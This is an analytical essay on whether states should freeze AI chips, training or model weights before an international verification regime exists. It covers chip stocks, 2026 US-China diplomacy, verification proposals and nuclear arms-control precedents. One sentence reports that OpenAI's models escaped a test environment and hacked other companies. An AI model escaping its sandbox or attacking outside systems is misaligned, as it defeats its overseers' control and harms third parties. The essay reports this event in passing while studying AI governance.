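# Freezing AI compute or model weights before an international verification regime exists

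## What a freeze would stop, and where negotiations stand

Under a freeze on AI compute or model weights, states would agree to stop adding to the computing power they use for AI, or to stop producing or spreading new trained models, while they negotiate a more permanent deal. That deal might limit how much computing power each country holds, or allow work on the most advanced AI only under mutual inspection. No such deal exists, and negotiating one would probably take years. Meanwhile, companies keep buying chips and training models, and supporters of freezing first suspect that each year of buying makes the eventual deal harder to reach. The obvious objection is that nobody has yet built the means to check whether a rival is complying with a freeze.

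### Chips, training and weights

An AI chip is a high-end processor for the vast amount of simple arithmetic that AI models need. Nvidia's H100 is the usual reference point. According to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, one chip costs about as much as a new car ($34,000 for the H100 in 2022) and draws about as much power as a microwave oven running constantly. The largest AI projects need tens to hundreds of thousands of them. One company, TSMC in Taiwan, fabricates nearly all the leading designs, and three firms make most of the specialised memory that goes into them. These bottlenecks make limiting the supply much more realistic than it would otherwise be.

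A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. An H100 can perform 1,979 trillion of them a second at 8-bit precision, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. If everyone on Earth did one sum a second without stopping, they would need nearly three days to match one second of the chip's work. The total number of FLOP measures the size of a training run. In an undated summary, Epoch AI listed Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. One H100 working at its full rated speed would need about 8,000 years for that, and 100,000 of them would need about a month. Real runs are slower because chips spend time waiting for data. Systems of that size already existed in early 2025, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that they used as much electricity as a medium-sized city. Newer models have probably overtaken Grok 4, since the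 compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

AI chips differ in computing power, so their totals are usually given in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database calculates these by dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's, then multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. A laboratory with one million H100-equivalents could run dozens of training runs the size of GPT-4's at the same time, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

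Training produces a model. Chips process enormous quantities of text and other data, gradually adjusting the model's internal numbers until its output improves. Inference is running the finished model to get answers or actions. Largely the same hardware can do both. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its compute in 2025 roughly evenly between inference, which served around a billion people, and research and development. In 2024, most of OpenAI's research compute went to experiments, and a smaller share went to final training runs. A rule that stopped only the big training runs would therefore leave most of the company's chips in use.

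A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. If each takes one byte, a trillion weights take up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model. Some developers, including the Chinese company DeepSeek, publish their weights for anyone to download (hence "open weights"), and nobody can recall the copies. Chips are much easier to track because they are bulky, run hot and need a large electricity supply.

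### Freeze, cap, pause, ban

A freeze is in effect a cap at whatever level each party has already reached. Suppose a country holds one million H100-equivalents on the day an agreement takes effect. Under a freeze, it could keep using them but not exceed one million. Under a negotiated cap, the limit could be two million, which would leave room to grow, or half a million, which would require the country to dismantle or hand over the rest. A freeze spares negotiators an argument about the number, but they still have to agree on the baseline date, when each party's holdings are counted to set its starting level.

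In a training pause, developers stop making new models for a limited time, while chip factories keep running and existing models stay in use. The pause may cover all new models or only those above a set amount of training compute, measured in FLOP. A ban has no planned end and outlaws something entirely, such as models above a given capability or the publication of their weights. A freeze on weights could mean that no one trains a model more powerful than existing ones, or only that no further copies leave their current holders. Proposals can combine these measures, and two people who both say "freeze" may mean different things.

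"No further growth" also needs a careful definition. Holding annual spending on chips steady would not hold the stock steady, since a flat budget still adds chips every year, and better ones. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) makes this point about a possible market slowdown, and adds that companies can research and train new models with a fixed amount of compute. So even a freeze on chips that everyone obeyed would not restrict algorithmic progress, the improvement in methods that lowers the compute needed for a given capability.

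### What a verification regime consists of

A verification regime is the set of declarations, inspections and technical checks by which parties to an agreement confirm that the others comply. Under nuclear safeguards, for example, governments declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors visit the sites, measure the material and install seals and cameras. In a version for AI, each party would declare its data centres, the chips in them and perhaps its large training runs. Inspectors would then compare the declarations with the hardware they find on site. Between visits, technical checks would continue, such as measurements of power use or records of the work that chips have done. Someone would also have to receive this evidence, and the parties would need a procedure for responding if it suggested a violation.

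AI has no international inspectorate with the right to enter data centres and count the chips. To check compliance, a government that joined a freeze today would have to rely on its own intelligence services and on public estimates like the one below.

### How many chips there are, and who has them

The best public count comes from Epoch AI, which bases it on earnings reports, analysts' estimates and press coverage. Epoch AI estimates that companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, three times as many as a year earlier. It guesses that about 16 million of these were running at that point if installation takes three months, or 12 million if it takes six. Most of the underlying estimates have a 90% confidence interval that spans roughly a factor of two, and the total leaves out smaller chip designers and doesn't subtract retired chips.

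Growth in AI compute has slowed since 2023 but is still very fast. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page for October and November 2026 puts growth in total compute at 2.6-fold a year and the doubling time for newly added capacity at nine months. According to Epoch AI, quarterly additions have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, when ChatGPT's success set off a rush for the H100. If the total kept growing 2.6-fold a year, the 20 million H100-equivalents of late 2025 would become about 52 million by the end of 2026. This is a crude extrapolation, but other signs of fast growth fit it. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents, twice as many as in the previous quarter and a tenth of everything the world had bought by the end of 2025. Spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year,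 or almost 1% of the world's economic output.

These growth rates depend on the unit. H100-equivalents measure theoretical peak arithmetic, but running AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) depends at least as much on memory and the links between chips. Epoch AI found that capacity for this kind of work grew 4.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, as the Russian technology site ixbt.com reported in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). By this measure, Nvidia's newer GB300 has eight times the capacity of the older H200, though its advantage in raw operations is far smaller. These capacity figures are also calculated, and in a check with one real model the GB300 delivered about half the predicted amount. Still, under a freeze measured in H100-equivalents, a country could replace old chips with new ones, stay within its limit, and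 run many more agents.

Ownership of AI compute is very concentrated. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at around 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, about a quarter of the world total and mostly its own TPUs. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) together hold over 70%, up from 63% in early 2024. Chinese companies own just over 5%, and their share has been falling.

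The Chinese figure excludes smuggled chips and any that Chinese firms rent abroad. Epoch AI estimates the smuggled stock through the end of 2025 at 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, with a median of 660,000. At the median, smuggled chips would make up about a third of all the compute in China and bring the Chinese total to about 2 million, a tenth of the world's. Epoch AI's separate study of customs records found that about 10% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in China and 72% in the United States. The agreement between the two shares gives them some support, but the more than fivefold range for smuggled chips shows that outsiders can't accurately count chips that their owners want to hide.

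OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware and instead rent from cloud companies. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's frontier laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. The total, about 6 million, was well under half of what was probably running. The rest was used for purposes such as ranking posts and advertisements, or by smaller AI developers and other cloud customers. A simple freeze on the world's chips would therefore limit the leading laboratories less than one might expect, because they could more than double their compute by renting capacity that already exists.

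### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

Governments have started to discuss AI accidents and weapons, but so far they have hardly discussed quantities, such as how much compute each country has. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed at a three-day summit in Washington in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November. Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", because it led China by at least a year. That lead could also be a reason to support a freeze, since a freeze at present levels would preserve an American lead in chips. Earlier that month, several heads of AI companies had called for a slowdown, and Trump had called the idea that AI might destroy humanity "a HOAX", according to Business Standard's *UN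 chief urges AI rivals to cooperate, warns against 'race on safety'*.

On 16 November the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese firms rent computing power. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen three days later and promised more cooperation on AI, but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. The most specific result came the next day, when US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. He added that this would not affect the competition between the two countries, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

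The United Nations has broader aims but less leverage. On 23 November, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to set up a multilateral framework for AI risks by next year, with independent and credible oversight (The Brussels Times, *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*). He suggested that countries begin with shared safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight (Head Topics, *UN chief Guterres calls for global AI risk management framework*). His term ends at the New Year, so his successor will be in office at the deadline. Member states had not yet chosen that successor when he spoke.

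None of these announcements limits chips, training runs or weights, or lets anyone inspect them. Talks on a cap, if they come, would start with almost nothing agreed, and the stock of AI compute would keep growing during them. At 2.6 times a year, it would grow almost sevenfold over two years of talks. About 85% of the capacity at signing would then have been bought after the talks began.

### Three ways accumulation could matter

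Whether that growth damages the prospects of a later agreement is really three questions, and the answers may differ.

Building more data centres before an agreement could make computing capacity harder to divide, because companies and governments that have just paid for them will resist giving them up. If the present trend in ownership continues, the gap between the countries with the most and least capacity will also have widened by the time they negotiate national shares.

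Growth in the stock of AI chips could make holdings harder to verify, because missing the same share would mean missing more chips. If inspectors missed 1% of the stock at the end of 2025, they would miss 200,000 H100-equivalents, about twice what OpenAI had at the end of 2023. After two more years of growth at the current rate, 1% would be 1.35 million, more than Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. But chips hidden today become a smaller share of the total as long as everyone else keeps buying, and a freeze would stop that share from shrinking.

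Continued growth in compute and model weights can make dangerous models harder to contain. More chips allow larger training runs and let more people run the resulting models. Someone may also steal or publish any new set of weights, and a chip freeze that begins afterwards would not remove the copies.

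## Whether to freeze first or build the means of verification first

A government worried about the buildup of AI chips and models can freeze now and work out later how to check on its rivals, or it can develop the checks first while the buildup continues. Both approaches have serious defenders. A few people think this is a false dilemma, because human inspectors could start work without any new technology.

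### What waiting could cost

The most systematic case against waiting is Peter Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026). Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival. He considers an agreement under which states would ban training runs above a set number of FLOP, gather AI chips into monitored data centres, and restrict research that would make the limit useless. He lists 15 developments that could make such an agreement much more difficult or impossible, and rates how hard each would be to undo.

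| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of hardware | | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new production | Tampering with monitoring |
| Limits on training compute | Algorithmic progress; new kinds of AI, or models that improve by running longer | Training spread across many small sites; failed research restrictions | |
| Catastrophically dangerous models | Developing one; releasing one; releasing one that can run without humans | | |
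| Politics | | Dependence on AI and public support for it; geopolitical change | Company influence; states refusing inspection; weak enforcement |

None of the five worst items in Barnett's table is about the number of chips. He writes that a wide spread of AI hardware might be effectively irreversible, but the table puts it one step lower, under "difficult". Chips matter more indirectly, because each increase in unmonitored hardware creates more places to use a better algorithm or run a dangerous model. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few, and nobody knows how to prove that a developer has deleted every copy. Barnett's ratings therefore support stopping dangerous training runs more strongly than stopping chip purchases.

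Barnett also argues that governments won't see the point of no return coming, because nobody knows how much untracked hardware is too much or can predict a model's capabilities before training it. He concludes that governments should act early. He recommends that they find existing hardware stockpiles, put location tracking on new chips, keep chip manufacturing concentrated, develop monitoring, make companies report their models' capabilities, and talk to China. But he says explicitly that these steps don't amount to a halt.

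An invisible threshold is a reason for caution, but it doesn't set a date, because someone could have made the same argument in 2023 and could make it again in 2030. The ratings are also Barnett's own judgements, and the evidence on one of the most important items is very imprecise. He cites estimates that algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given capability by between 3-fold and 60-fold a year. A thousandfold cut would take about six years at the low rate and less than two at the high rate, in which case a limit on training compute might become useless before negotiators finished drafting it.

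Some people want to stop at once, partly because they expect stopping to become too expensive. In *We need a hardware moratorium now* (2026), the technology executive Itay Knaan Harpaz proposes a full halt to the production and sale of new AI chips for training data centres. Governments would enforce it at the chip factories and through export controls on the machines that print the most advanced chips. Only one company, based in the Netherlands, makes those machines. Knaan Harpaz argues that stopping in 2023 would have cost tens of billions of dollars in venture capital. By early 2026, seven technology companies made up 34% of the S&P 500, and AI investment had supplied between 20% and 40% of American economic growth the year before. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that about 40% of the stock market now depends on investors' expectations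 for AI, and that a record third of American wealth is in those shares. Knaan Harpaz expects that at some point no politician will be able to impose a halt, however great the danger.

These figures measure how exposed the economy is, not what a freeze would cost. Existing data centres would keep running and earning money, and their owners could probably charge more once nobody could add capacity. Chip makers would suffer most. But investors have priced in years of further growth, so a crash is a real possibility, and more likely than it would have been in 2023.

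It is less clear whether delay makes a freeze politically harder. A commenter on Knaan Harpaz's post doubted that the obstacles to a halt are growing much, and pointed to rising public concern about wages. Some evidence supports this view. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank that wants more data centres, reports that a large majority of Americans in a recent Gallup poll opposed having one in their area. It also reports that New York has paused permits for the largest new ones and that fourteen states are considering moratoriums. So a freeze may be getting easier for politicians to propose even as it gets more expensive for investors. Knaan Harpaz says he could be wrong because China might refuse to join, better algorithms could make the halt irrelevant, or existing chips may already be enough for dangerous training runs.

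### Building the tools first

Many of the people who build leading models want the means to slow down but aren't asking to slow down yet. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped a test environment and hacked other companies, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". Zvi Mowshowitz reprints the full text, with 1,224 signatures, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. The signers warn that AI may soon automate AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. They write that no company or country wants to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow everyone down together. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

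*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) lists among the signatories Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that his company had helped with the wording. By 2 August the statement had 1,324 signatories, including OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, according to Willison (2026). Support was lower among ordinary staff. A tally that Mowshowitz quotes found that about 10% of Anthropic's employees, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's had signed on the first day.

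A company gives up nothing today by asking for tools, which probably helped the organisers collect signatures from fierce competitors. Nate Soares of MIRI complained that the statement understated the danger. If engineers disagreed this much about whether a bridge would collapse, he wrote, the authorities would close it immediately.

IFP later turned the request into 23 recommendations. It proposes an if-then rule in which experts would first set thresholds defining which kinds of automated AI research are too dangerous. Nobody would have to stop anything until a company crossed one of those thresholds. The government would then give that company incentives to move chips and staff to serving customers or to safety research.

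Much of the programme is about verification technology. A consortium of government and industry would build test clusters, and then a pilot data centre whose work outsiders could check. It would also run a contest in which teams sign mock agreements, run real AI work on small clusters, and win prizes for cheating undetected or for proving that someone else cheated. That would be a good test, since parties to a real agreement would have strong reason to tamper with the verification devices. IFP says that barely 50 people worldwide work in the field, even by optimistic counts. A fairly modest budget might therefore speed it up a lot.

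IFP's best argument for building verification tools first is that better tools would let countries limit only the most dangerous AI activities and leave medical research or customer service alone. A reliable international deal today would probably need large-scale inspections or the closure of data centres. Without better tools, IFP warns, "pacing" could become a euphemism for a pause.

The drawback of building the means of verification first is the delay. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) concludes that existing hardware is enough to verify some agreements, and that rules for AI work in data centres could become verifiable within a few years if governments made a serious effort. At the present growth rate of 2.6-fold a year, the world's stock of AI compute would be almost 18 times larger after three years.

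IFP also wants Congress to make data centres and power plants easier to build, which would add to that growth. Fist, Khan and colleagues' *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* leaves open whether slowing down would ever be worthwhile, and favours measures that would be useful even if automated AI research turned out to be harmless. Someone who shares that uncertainty has good reason to wait for precise tools, but someone who expects disaster within two or three years doesn't, and would accept much cruder ones.

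### Signing before the tools are ready

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, would reach an agreement before the technology to monitor it exists. Its July 2026 scenario, "AI 2040: Plan A", which it presents as a recommendation rather than a prediction, describes the United States and China making such a deal. In the scenario, the deal delays superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) from 2030 to 2040.

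Two accounts by other writers give the order of steps most clearly. In *A short summary of AI 2040*, each country first declares its compute, and the whole world then pauses new training runs, probably by limiting data centres to inference. Long negotiations follow. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the two governments take joint control of new chips at the factories, then trace existing ones through sales records (the group expects to find 98.5% of them), and finally move nearly all of them into data centres that the other side's auditors can enter. The devices that monitor those sites would take one or two years to develop. When training resumes, companies have to publish their methods, and both countries gradually raise a shared ceiling on capabilities.

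If the freeze comes first, engineers build the means of verification while training is stopped, and two governments that have already signed have a strong reason to fund them. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Kokotajlo, puts the cost of the initial verification hardware in the single-digit billions of dollars. That is less than 1% of what the world now spends on AI chips and data centres in a year.

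But money won't settle who gains from the deal. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A attracts China by offering access to algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington is least likely to make. A deal that preserved a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment. The scenario avoids part of this difficulty by assuming that the American government acts wisely. Its authors give something like Plan A only a 5–20% chance of happening.

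Kokotajlo now thinks that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argues that Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress, so slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. IFP cites an American industry estimate that the US lead, now about eight months, would grow by another seven if Chinese companies could no longer train their models on the outputs of American ones. This suggests that he is partly right. If American models stopped improving, China would lose a useful shortcut but could still make progress.

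Plan A also needs a way to check that both sides are complying before the devices are ready. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes what it calls whole-lab inspection. American and Chinese inspectors would work alongside the staff of each other's leading laboratories, with read-only access to messages, code, work logs and records of chip use. They could also question employees and look at the hardware. Most AI companies already log this information for their own purposes, so the inspectors would mainly need permission to read it. The essay presents the arrangement as a temporary measure that could work for years while engineers develop better methods.

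The essay responds to people who say that a slowdown has to wait for new technology. They reason that no country would accept monitoring that exposed its companies' secrets, and that the devices meant to protect those secrets can't yet withstand a determined government. A state with physical control of its chips could extract their cryptographic keys or fake their workloads. Whole-lab inspection avoids the need for such devices by giving up on secrecy. The essay argues that the loss would be small, because employees change jobs, researchers publish, and foreign spies can already steal most of what they want.

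That last claim is weak, because if secrets were already so easy to take, China would have less reason to want inspectors in California, and American companies less reason to keep them out. IFP also takes theft seriously, but concludes that the United States should protect model weights much better, since losing them could wipe out its lead. The essay also compares AI inspectors with the Americans and Russians who counted each other's warheads, but the warhead inspectors didn't get to read the design files. Barnett thinks world leaders are unlikely to accept such intrusive checks today, though they might if they came to fear a catastrophe.

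The papers disagree less about the technology than their titles suggest. IFP also says that a deal today could rest on large-scale inspections. The dispute is over whether governments would ever let the inspectors in. A frightening enough accident could change their willingness much faster than an engineering programme could.

### Cheating and lost leverage

A country that freezes without being able to check on its rival may hand over its lead. Axios compares the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. IFP argues that a larger lead would give American negotiators more bargaining power when offering to slow down, and would give American companies room to be careful. It estimates that the United States has about ten times China's AI compute, and thinks tighter export controls could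 raise this to well over a hundred times, which would add several months to the lead in capabilities. If the government also stopped Chinese companies from training on the outputs of American models, the lead might at best grow to more than two years. The Baruch Plan of 1946 is a precedent, since under it the United States would have given up its atomic bombs only once international controls were working.

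Leverage is useful only if the other side still wants a deal. If Friedman is right about how Beijing would see a permanent American advantage, a hundredfold lead might push China towards building its own chips faster. Knaan Harpaz also claims that leverage comes from halting first, because a halt already in force puts a country in a stronger position than one it only proposes. That seems true if the country can credibly threaten to resume, and doubtful otherwise.

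A small example shows how cheating affects the value of a freeze. Suppose two countries sign one, and each would have scored 0 if both had kept growing instead. If both comply, each scores 4, because the world is safer and a lasting deal is easier to reach. If one cheats undetected, it scores 4 plus a bonus, while the honest country falls behind and scores −10. If the honest country catches the cheater, the freeze collapses. The honest country then scores −1 for the time it lost, and the cheater scores −2 because of sanctions.

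Let *g* be the bonus and *p* the chance of detection. A cheater gets (1 − *p*)(4 + *g*) − 2*p* on average, which exceeds the 4 it would get by complying whenever *p* is below *g*/(*g* + 6). Removing the incentive to cheat therefore takes a 25% chance of detection when the bonus is 2, 50% when it is 6, and 75% when it is 18. The table shows the honest country's average result if its rival cheats whenever it would gain on average by doing so.

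| Chance of detection | Bonus of 2 | Bonus of 6 | Bonus of 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −9.1 | −9.1 | −9.1 |
| 30% | +4 | −7.3 | −7.3 |
| 60% | +4 | +4 | −4.6 |
| 80% | +4 | +4 | +4 |

The freeze beats continued growth wherever the number is positive. Satellites, spies and sales records give some chance of detecting cheating even without inspectors, so a freeze without them isn't necessarily in the top row. That chance may be enough if cheating brings only a small advantage.

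Two governments can also manage with worse verification if both are more afraid of AI. Suppose both think racing is so dangerous that a working freeze is worth 10 instead of 4. A cheater then has more to lose if the freeze collapses, so the required chances of detection fall to about 14%, 33% and 60%.

The example also shows how waiting could go wrong. With a bonus of 6 and a 30% chance of detection, a freeze today would fail. If two years of work on verification tools raised the chance to 70%, the freeze would succeed. But if hidden chips and better algorithms raised the bonus to 18 in the meantime, even 70% would be too low, and the honest country would end up with −3.7. Waiting helps only if detection improves faster than the rewards of cheating grow, and most of the hardware and algorithm problems on Barnett's list would either raise those rewards or make cheating harder to detect.

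All these scores are invented, but the chip counts give a rough idea of how large some might be. At the end of 2025, the five biggest American owners had about 14 million H100-equivalents and China had about 2 million. If the United States froze its stock and China secretly kept growing at the world's current rate, China would need about two years to catch up. It would also have to hide about 12 million H100-equivalents, more than half of all the AI computing power bought worldwide by the end of 2025. An American government could therefore tolerate quite poor verification of a freeze on chips for a year or so. A freeze on training is riskier, because a cheater could use chips it already owns and might gain an important advantage within months.

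## Arms talks held while arsenals kept growing

Diplomats have negotiated over nuclear weapons since 1946, and arsenals grew for most of that time. In the three cases below, talks went ahead without a freeze, and the deal either failed or came out weaker. This is weak evidence that the buildup was the cause, because governments that distrust each other tend both to build weapons and to refuse deals. Timing helps separate the two explanations. If the buildup was the cause, the parties' positions should have started fairly close and moved apart as stockpiles grew, whereas if distrust was the cause, they should have been far apart from the first day.

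### The Baruch Plan: control first or prohibition first

In January 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, the United Nations set up a commission on the control of atomic energy. A group of American consultants led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer decided that inspections alone couldn't keep atomic energy peaceful. According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), the group wanted an international authority to own the mines, refineries and plants that produced bomb material. The authority would spread its plants across several countries so that no country would hold all of them if the deal collapsed.

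Bernard Baruch, a financier and President Truman's delegate, made this plan stricter and presented it on 14 June. Violators would face swift punishment, which no member of the Security Council could veto. The deal would take effect in stages, beginning with a survey of Soviet resources, and the United States would give up very little at first. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained that Moscow held only two cards, American ignorance of its research and of its uranium. Baruch was asking Moscow to give up both before the United States decided whether to continue.

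Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months of the treaty taking effect. They would consider how to check compliance only after that, according to OSTI, the US Energy Department's scientific information office. The United States would therefore have had to disarm before anyone could inspect the Soviet Union. The veto would stay, and each country would punish its own violators.

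The Soviet position softened a little. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* summarises documents from Stalin's files, which show that a scientific adviser warned in October that Moscow seemed to oppose any verification. In November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system, but the order of steps remained in dispute. In December ten members of the commission voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan could not be adopted because Moscow had a veto in the Security Council. Two years later, when the delegates were discussing production quotas, a draft Soviet directive still called the quotas useless without a prohibition of atomic weapons.

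Both countries continued their bomb programmes throughout. The table shows the official American figures from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* beside the higher ones from the *Table of US Nuclear Warheads* by NRDC, an American environmental group. NRDC counts at the end of the year, which may explain part of the difference.

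| Year | US bombs, Department of Energy | US bombs, NRDC | Meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 | Stalin orders a crash bomb programme in August |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 | Baruch and Gromyko present their plans |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 | The Security Council asks for a second report |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 | Moscow still wants prohibition first |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 | The Soviet Union tests its first bomb in August |

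By the timing test, the growth of the American arsenal had little to do with the failure of the Baruch Plan. The two sides were furthest apart when the United States had about nine bombs, and were having much the same argument when it had 50. Stalin had started his programme ten months before Baruch presented the plan. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure overdetermined, meaning that several causes would each have been enough. Stalin wouldn't admit foreign inspectors, many American officials thought they needed the bomb to defend Europe, and most of them expected to keep their monopoly for years. If Truman had frozen his stock at nine in June 1946, Stalin would still have faced a country that had the bomb and knew how to make more.

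The buildup did make arsenals harder to verify later. In 1946 nearly all the world's bomb material came from a few American plants, so inspectors with full access could probably have accounted for it. By 1955 the United States had 2,422 weapons and the Soviet Union had a growing arsenal. In a disarmament proposal that May, the Soviet government conceded that inspectors might fail to find bombs that a country had hidden. Better relations could not have recovered the missing records. Negotiators increasingly turned to what they could monitor from outside, such as weapons tests and missiles.

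The closest parallel with AI is the order of steps. Part of China's bargaining strength is that outsiders don't know how many chips it has. The AI Futures Project's Plan A would begin with declarations from everyone, which is fairer than the survey Baruch proposed, but the weaker side would still give up more by revealing its position.

The comparison doesn't hold as well for numbers. Large businesses run on AI chips, whereas the nine bombs of 1946 had no commercial use. Zaidi and Dafoe also note that extra nuclear weapons add little once a country is sure it can retaliate after an attack, and that AI has no obvious plateau of this kind. The number of chips may therefore matter to a deal in a way that the number of bombs didn't in 1946, so the case is weaker support for waiting than it seems.

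### Multiple warheads and the launcher freeze

By the late 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union could count each other's missile launchers by satellite. That count was about to become much less useful because engineers were developing the MIRV (multiple independently targetable reentry vehicle), which lets one missile drop several nuclear warheads on widely separated targets. The United States first tested it in August 1968, mainly as a way to overwhelm the missile defences that the Soviet Union was building around Moscow.

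Nobody could see from outside how many warheads a missile carried, as Senator Edmund Muskie pointed out in a 1969 speech in the Congressional Record. The House Committee on Foreign Affairs' *Diplomatic and Strategic Impact of Multiple Warhead Missiles* (1969) explains that one silo might hold a single warhead or more than a dozen. To be certain of the number, inspectors would have to watch the owner remove the missile's covering, and the Soviet Union had always refused such visits. Each country could, however, observe the other's flight tests.

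A ban was therefore checkable only while both sides still needed to test. Once one side had tested enough to trust the weapon, the other would have to assume that the weapon was already in silos. The committee's report calls this the "point of no return". In October 1969, the committee found no firm evidence that either country had reached it. Even under a test ban, the Soviet Union might hide tests by releasing just one warhead from a multiple-warhead missile, launching from deep inside its territory, or using clouds of metal chaff to confuse American radar. To address this, the committee proposed side agreements on how future missile launches should look.

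In April 1969, Senator Edward Brooke, a Republican, urged President Nixon to propose a moratorium on testing, and 113 members of the House backed similar resolutions. Gerard Smith, who ran the government's arms control agency, went further with a plan called "Stop Where We Are". It would have frozen missile launchers and banned both MIRVs and missile defences, much as the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 had halted most battleship building. In *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense Laird*, Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, called the moratorium the plan's only urgent issue. *Memorandum From the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (Wheeler)* describes a simpler trade that Smith also suggested, in which both sides would suspend multiple-warhead tests if the Soviet Union started no new missiles. The Joint Chiefs had already rejected Smith's freeze, arguing that "a moratorium implies trust".

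According to Kieninger (2016), in *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, the United States had test-flown seven land-based MIRV missiles by June 1969 and had scheduled 21 more tests for the following year. Nixon forbade Smith to offer the freeze. In April 1970 the Senate voted 72 to 6 for Brooke's resolution, which called for a mutual halt to testing and deployment but didn't bind the president. The Democratic leadership had endorsed it two days before the vote (Congressional Record, 1970).

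That month each side offered a ban that suited its programme. The Americans, who had nearly finished testing, would have banned tests and deployment but allowed production, with inspectors on site. The Soviets, who were behind, would have banned production and deployment but allowed tests, without inspectors. An American briefing paper, *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), blames Moscow for proposing to ban activities that nobody could verify. Kieninger, who worked from the American archives, argues that Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, insisted on inspectors because he expected a refusal. Kissinger's own science advisers thought American intelligence could monitor a MIRV ban without inspectors.

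The United States finished its MIRV tests that summer, and Moscow would no longer accept a ban on flight tests alone, which would have left only the Americans with a proven weapon. Kieninger gives 1971 or 1972 as the planned start of deployment, but the first MIRVed Minuteman III missiles were already in silos in the summer of 1970.

The two countries signed their first strategic arms agreement, SALT I, in May 1972. For five years, it froze launchers for land-based missiles at 1,054 American and 1,607 Soviet, and launchers for submarine missiles at 656 American and 740 Soviet. Each side could still modernise its launchers within set size limits, according to the Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, and the agreement did not limit the number of warheads on each missile. A White House letter from that June put the number of warheads at about 5,900 on the 1,710 American missiles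 and 3,700 for the Soviet Union.

The United States kept building warheads during the talks. The Department of Energy lists 684 new warheads in 1969, 219 in 1970, 1,073 in 1971 and 1,546 in 1972, excluding every type still in service in 1994. Over the same four years, the total explosive power of the American stockpile fell by 27% because the new warheads were smaller than the ones they replaced. The arsenal therefore stood still when measured by launchers, shrank when measured by megatons, and grew rapidly when measured by warheads on missiles. Measuring compute in H100-equivalents could mislead in the same way, because it doesn't capture how many agents a chip can run.

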